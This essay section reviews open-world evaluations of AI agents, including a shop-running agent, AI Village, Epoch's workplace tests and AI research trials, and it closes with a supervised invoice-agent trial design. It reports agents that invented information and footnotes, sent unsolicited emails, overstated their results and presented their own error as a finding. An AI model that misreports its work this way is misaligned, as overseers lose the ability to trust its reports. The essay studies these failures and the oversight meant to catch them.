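Other open-world evaluations have uncovered failures that are hard to imagine on a list of tasks. Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend in June 2025, with a Claude agent called Claudius running a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and it lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts. According to Kapoor and colleagues, a later version reported a profit every week, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked it into giving everything away. In a third phase, an agent named Luna received a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and had to choose the products, hire human staff and make a profit.

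A test author could have listed "customers ask for discounts", but the specific arguments that emptied the shop came from people who wanted free goods and kept trying until something worked. The simulated customers in most benchmarks are polite and gain nothing from free goods, so they lack that motive to keep trying.

AI Village, run by the organisation AI Digest since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers and a shared group chat, and sets them goals such as raising money for charity or organising an in-person event. During 2025 the agents often got stuck in unproductive loops and misjudged their own progress, though models from late in the year did better. Kapoor and colleagues also report that agents in the village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In a simulated mailbox, those emails would not have bothered any real people, and a grader that counted donations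 might have scored them as effort.

These projects also use up the time and patience of strangers, none of whom had agreed to take part in an experiment. That is a reason to keep the projects small and watch them closely.

### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested agents on jobs that its own staff do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the first attempt, in February, when the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from recent work:

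- Rebuild the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working page, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the original.
- Write an article about a survey of AI forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 left out graphs, links and some of the survey's questions.
- Copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

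Ho judged each result by whether he would use it, and he would have used none of them. During the third task, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho expected AI to have even odds of being able to do each task at some point between late 2027 and early 2029.

In October, Epoch turned this into a more systematic test. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe how Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task, without human help.

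In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), graders used rubrics listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong et al. warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or returned every result if an employee had submitted it.

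Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time and the staff have begun to automate it. Dropping such tasks is sensible, but it makes the average score a poor measure of progress. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the score could stay at 65% while the work left for people shrinks.

By November there were newer models, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The set of tasks is too small to measure this gap precisely, but a company choosing between the two models would not have learned about it from the index.

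Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch graded by hand, and letting the models grade would probably have produced a more flattering result.

### Missing context or missing skill

Some of these failures may happen because the agent lacks context, which a company can supply itself, and others because it lacks skill, which has to come from the developer.

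The clearest case of missing context is Ho's article. He thought Opus 4.5 did poorly partly because it knew too little about how he likes to write, so he gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The model then added the graphs and links, but the text was still stilted and inaccurate in places and contained new mistakes, and Ho preferred to start again from scratch. Giving the model the missing context fixed some of the problems, so the rest must have had another cause. Epoch AI lists weak data analysis and graph-making among the causes.

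In a pilot experiment, Astra made a mistake unrelated to context. It set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, even though its own results contained everything it needed to detect the mistake.

A chart by Fable 5.1 is harder to classify. The model had many examples of Epoch's style, yet it put so much into the chart that a reader could hardly take it in, while an Epoch designer drew something clean and simple. The examples may have provided enough context, and the model lacked the skill to learn from them. Or it may have needed just one written sentence about how much a chart should show, which nobody had written because designers don't need it. Epoch could find out by adding the sentence and running the task again, just as an evaluator can rerun the invoice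 test with the dispute mentioned in the instruction.

The published examples point more to weak judgement than to missing facts. This fits Mantell and Stewart's observation that the best models did well on clearly defined work and worse on designing experiments and interpreting results. However, Hong and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, so it would be wrong to count them. Allowing only one attempt also makes the test harsher than a real first week, since Ho remarked that even his own drafts get many comments from colleagues before publication.

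### When the original authors are the judges

Scientific research is an extreme case of work that nobody can fully specify in advance, because nobody knows the right result until the research is done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both results.

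Because the work was unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. People who have spent months on a question are also among the best judges of what would count as progress on it. But they may be attached to their own approach, and someone outside the project might have judged an unusual answer more favorably. Two questions are too few to tell how much this mattered. METR's staff were likewise unimpressed by the evaluations that models designed for them in November.

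*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that relies less on personal judgment. Agents tried to invent a training technique that improved performance as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, and the agents' reports overstated their results. A numerical target and a pair of expert reviews therefore led to similar conclusions, which makes it less likely that the authors in the other study were merely being possessive.

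### What one run can prove

Critics can easily dismiss open-world evaluations as unscientific, and Kapoor and colleagues list most of the objections themselves. The most obvious is that a single success is weak evidence of how often an agent will succeed. At 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5%. They answer that one success is enough to show that something is possible, and that evaluators should also report success rates for a given budget where they can afford the runs. Evaluators should certainly report how many attempts they made. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so a report that described only the successful run would mislead readers.

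The same arithmetic makes it hard to compare models. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and another 60%, and each gets one run. The better agent wins 32% of such comparisons, the worse one wins 12%, and 56% are ties. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models. A company that needs a ranking should use a suite with many tasks.

No one can repeat the App Store test exactly, with the same reviewers and the same queue. Benchmarks give researchers a shared target, and the statistician David Donoho has credited much of machine learning's success to such targets. Kapoor and colleagues accept losing that shared target because standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks different from real work. If the evaluator publishes the logs, other researchers can check the analysis, but not whether a second run would have gone the same way.

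Human help makes it harder to tell how much of the result to credit to the agent. Each intervention gets the agent past an irrelevant obstacle but also makes it look more independent than it was. Detailed records reduce this problem, but someone still has to classify each event. Kapoor and colleagues describe their decision to blame the OpenClaw crash on infrastructure as a judgement call. Another evaluator might count the harness's crashes against the agent, since a company using the agent would have to deal with them too.

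The logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. Reading 100 million tokens would take a person 5,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Evaluators therefore use models to search the logs, but any search may miss something. Publishing the logs lets more people examine them, which helps most when the run attracts enough interest for people to do so.

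The internet is the hardest problem to solve, because an agent may succeed through its own ability or by finding someone's account of the same task, and there is more to find every year. Agents in a second App Store test in 2027 could have read about the first. Evaluators can save the pages an agent visited and check whether any of them gave away the answer. They can also date their results and avoid treating a later run as a repetition.

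These objections are strongest when someone uses one impressive run to predict everyday performance. They are much weaker when the run reveals a failure, because one log is enough to show that an agent can invent a phone number when a form requires one.

### A supervised trial of the invoice agent

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked a clear construct, a record of interventions, public logs or a joint account of cost and capability. They offer six recommendations, which they regard as preliminary. The invented company could follow them in a four-week trial with about 160 real invoices, in which the agent prepares each payment and the bookkeeper releases it:

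1. Specify the construct. People disagreed about Carlini's compiler partly because nobody had settled whether it should meet the standards of a demonstration or of a finished product. The evaluator writes down that the trial tests whether the agent handles at least 98 of 100 domestic invoices correctly and stops when a fact gives it good reason to.
2. Do dry runs. For two days, the agent works on last month's bills while the bank connection and outgoing email are off. This should bring expired passwords and missing permissions to light before they spoil the trial.
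3. Monitor the agent as it works. A second model flags anything odd, such as a reference number that appears in no record, and software limits how many emails the agent can send to outsiders in a day. The bookkeeper's release of each payment is the last safeguard, as Apple's human release step was for the app.
4. Document interventions. The evaluator notes when each person stepped in, why, and what they did, using categories that everyone agreed on before the trial.
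5. Analyse the logs and release them. The company can't publish its suppliers' bank details, but it can publish a redacted version and give the full logs to its outside auditor.
6. Report the cost. Prices in the survey ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands, with no clear relation to difficulty. The company should include its employees' time, and find out how much the agent spends on checking an empty mailbox.

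Suppose a person steps in 14 times during the four weeks. Eight times the bank requires a code from somebody's phone, once the accounting system crashes, and five times the bookkeeper blocks a payment that the agent shouldn't have prepared. All 160 invoices end up correct, but the agent gets only 155 right, or about 97%. With five errors in 160, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The trial neither confirms nor refutes the claim of 98%, and the company will need more invoices to decide.

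The bookkeeper may also have missed something, particularly after approving a hundred correct payments in a row. To measure this, the evaluator can slip ten wrong payments into her queue and have the bank connection block any she approves. If she catches eight of the ten, and also catches five real errors, there were probably about six real errors in total.

Her checks also affect the cost. Checking all 160 invoices at two minutes each takes her 320 minutes, compared with the 480 she would need to process them herself. The agent therefore saves 160 minutes of her time, worth €80 at €30 an hour. If the model's fees also come to €80, the company has not yet saved any money. If she later checks only one payment in ten, the agent will save her about seven and a half hours every four weeks, but more of its mistakes will reach the bank.

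The finance manager owns the sham cleaning firm, which would send one €900 bill during the trial. If the agent notices the door log and asks him about it, he will presumably tell it to pay. The bookkeeper then releases the payment, and the finance manager counts it as correct, because he is the one who judges the agent's decisions. The evaluator should therefore have an auditor from outside his department review a random sample of the decisions, including the agent's questions and who answered them. The auditor might not think to check a door log, but will find the agent's question about it in the record, with the finance manager named as the person who answered.
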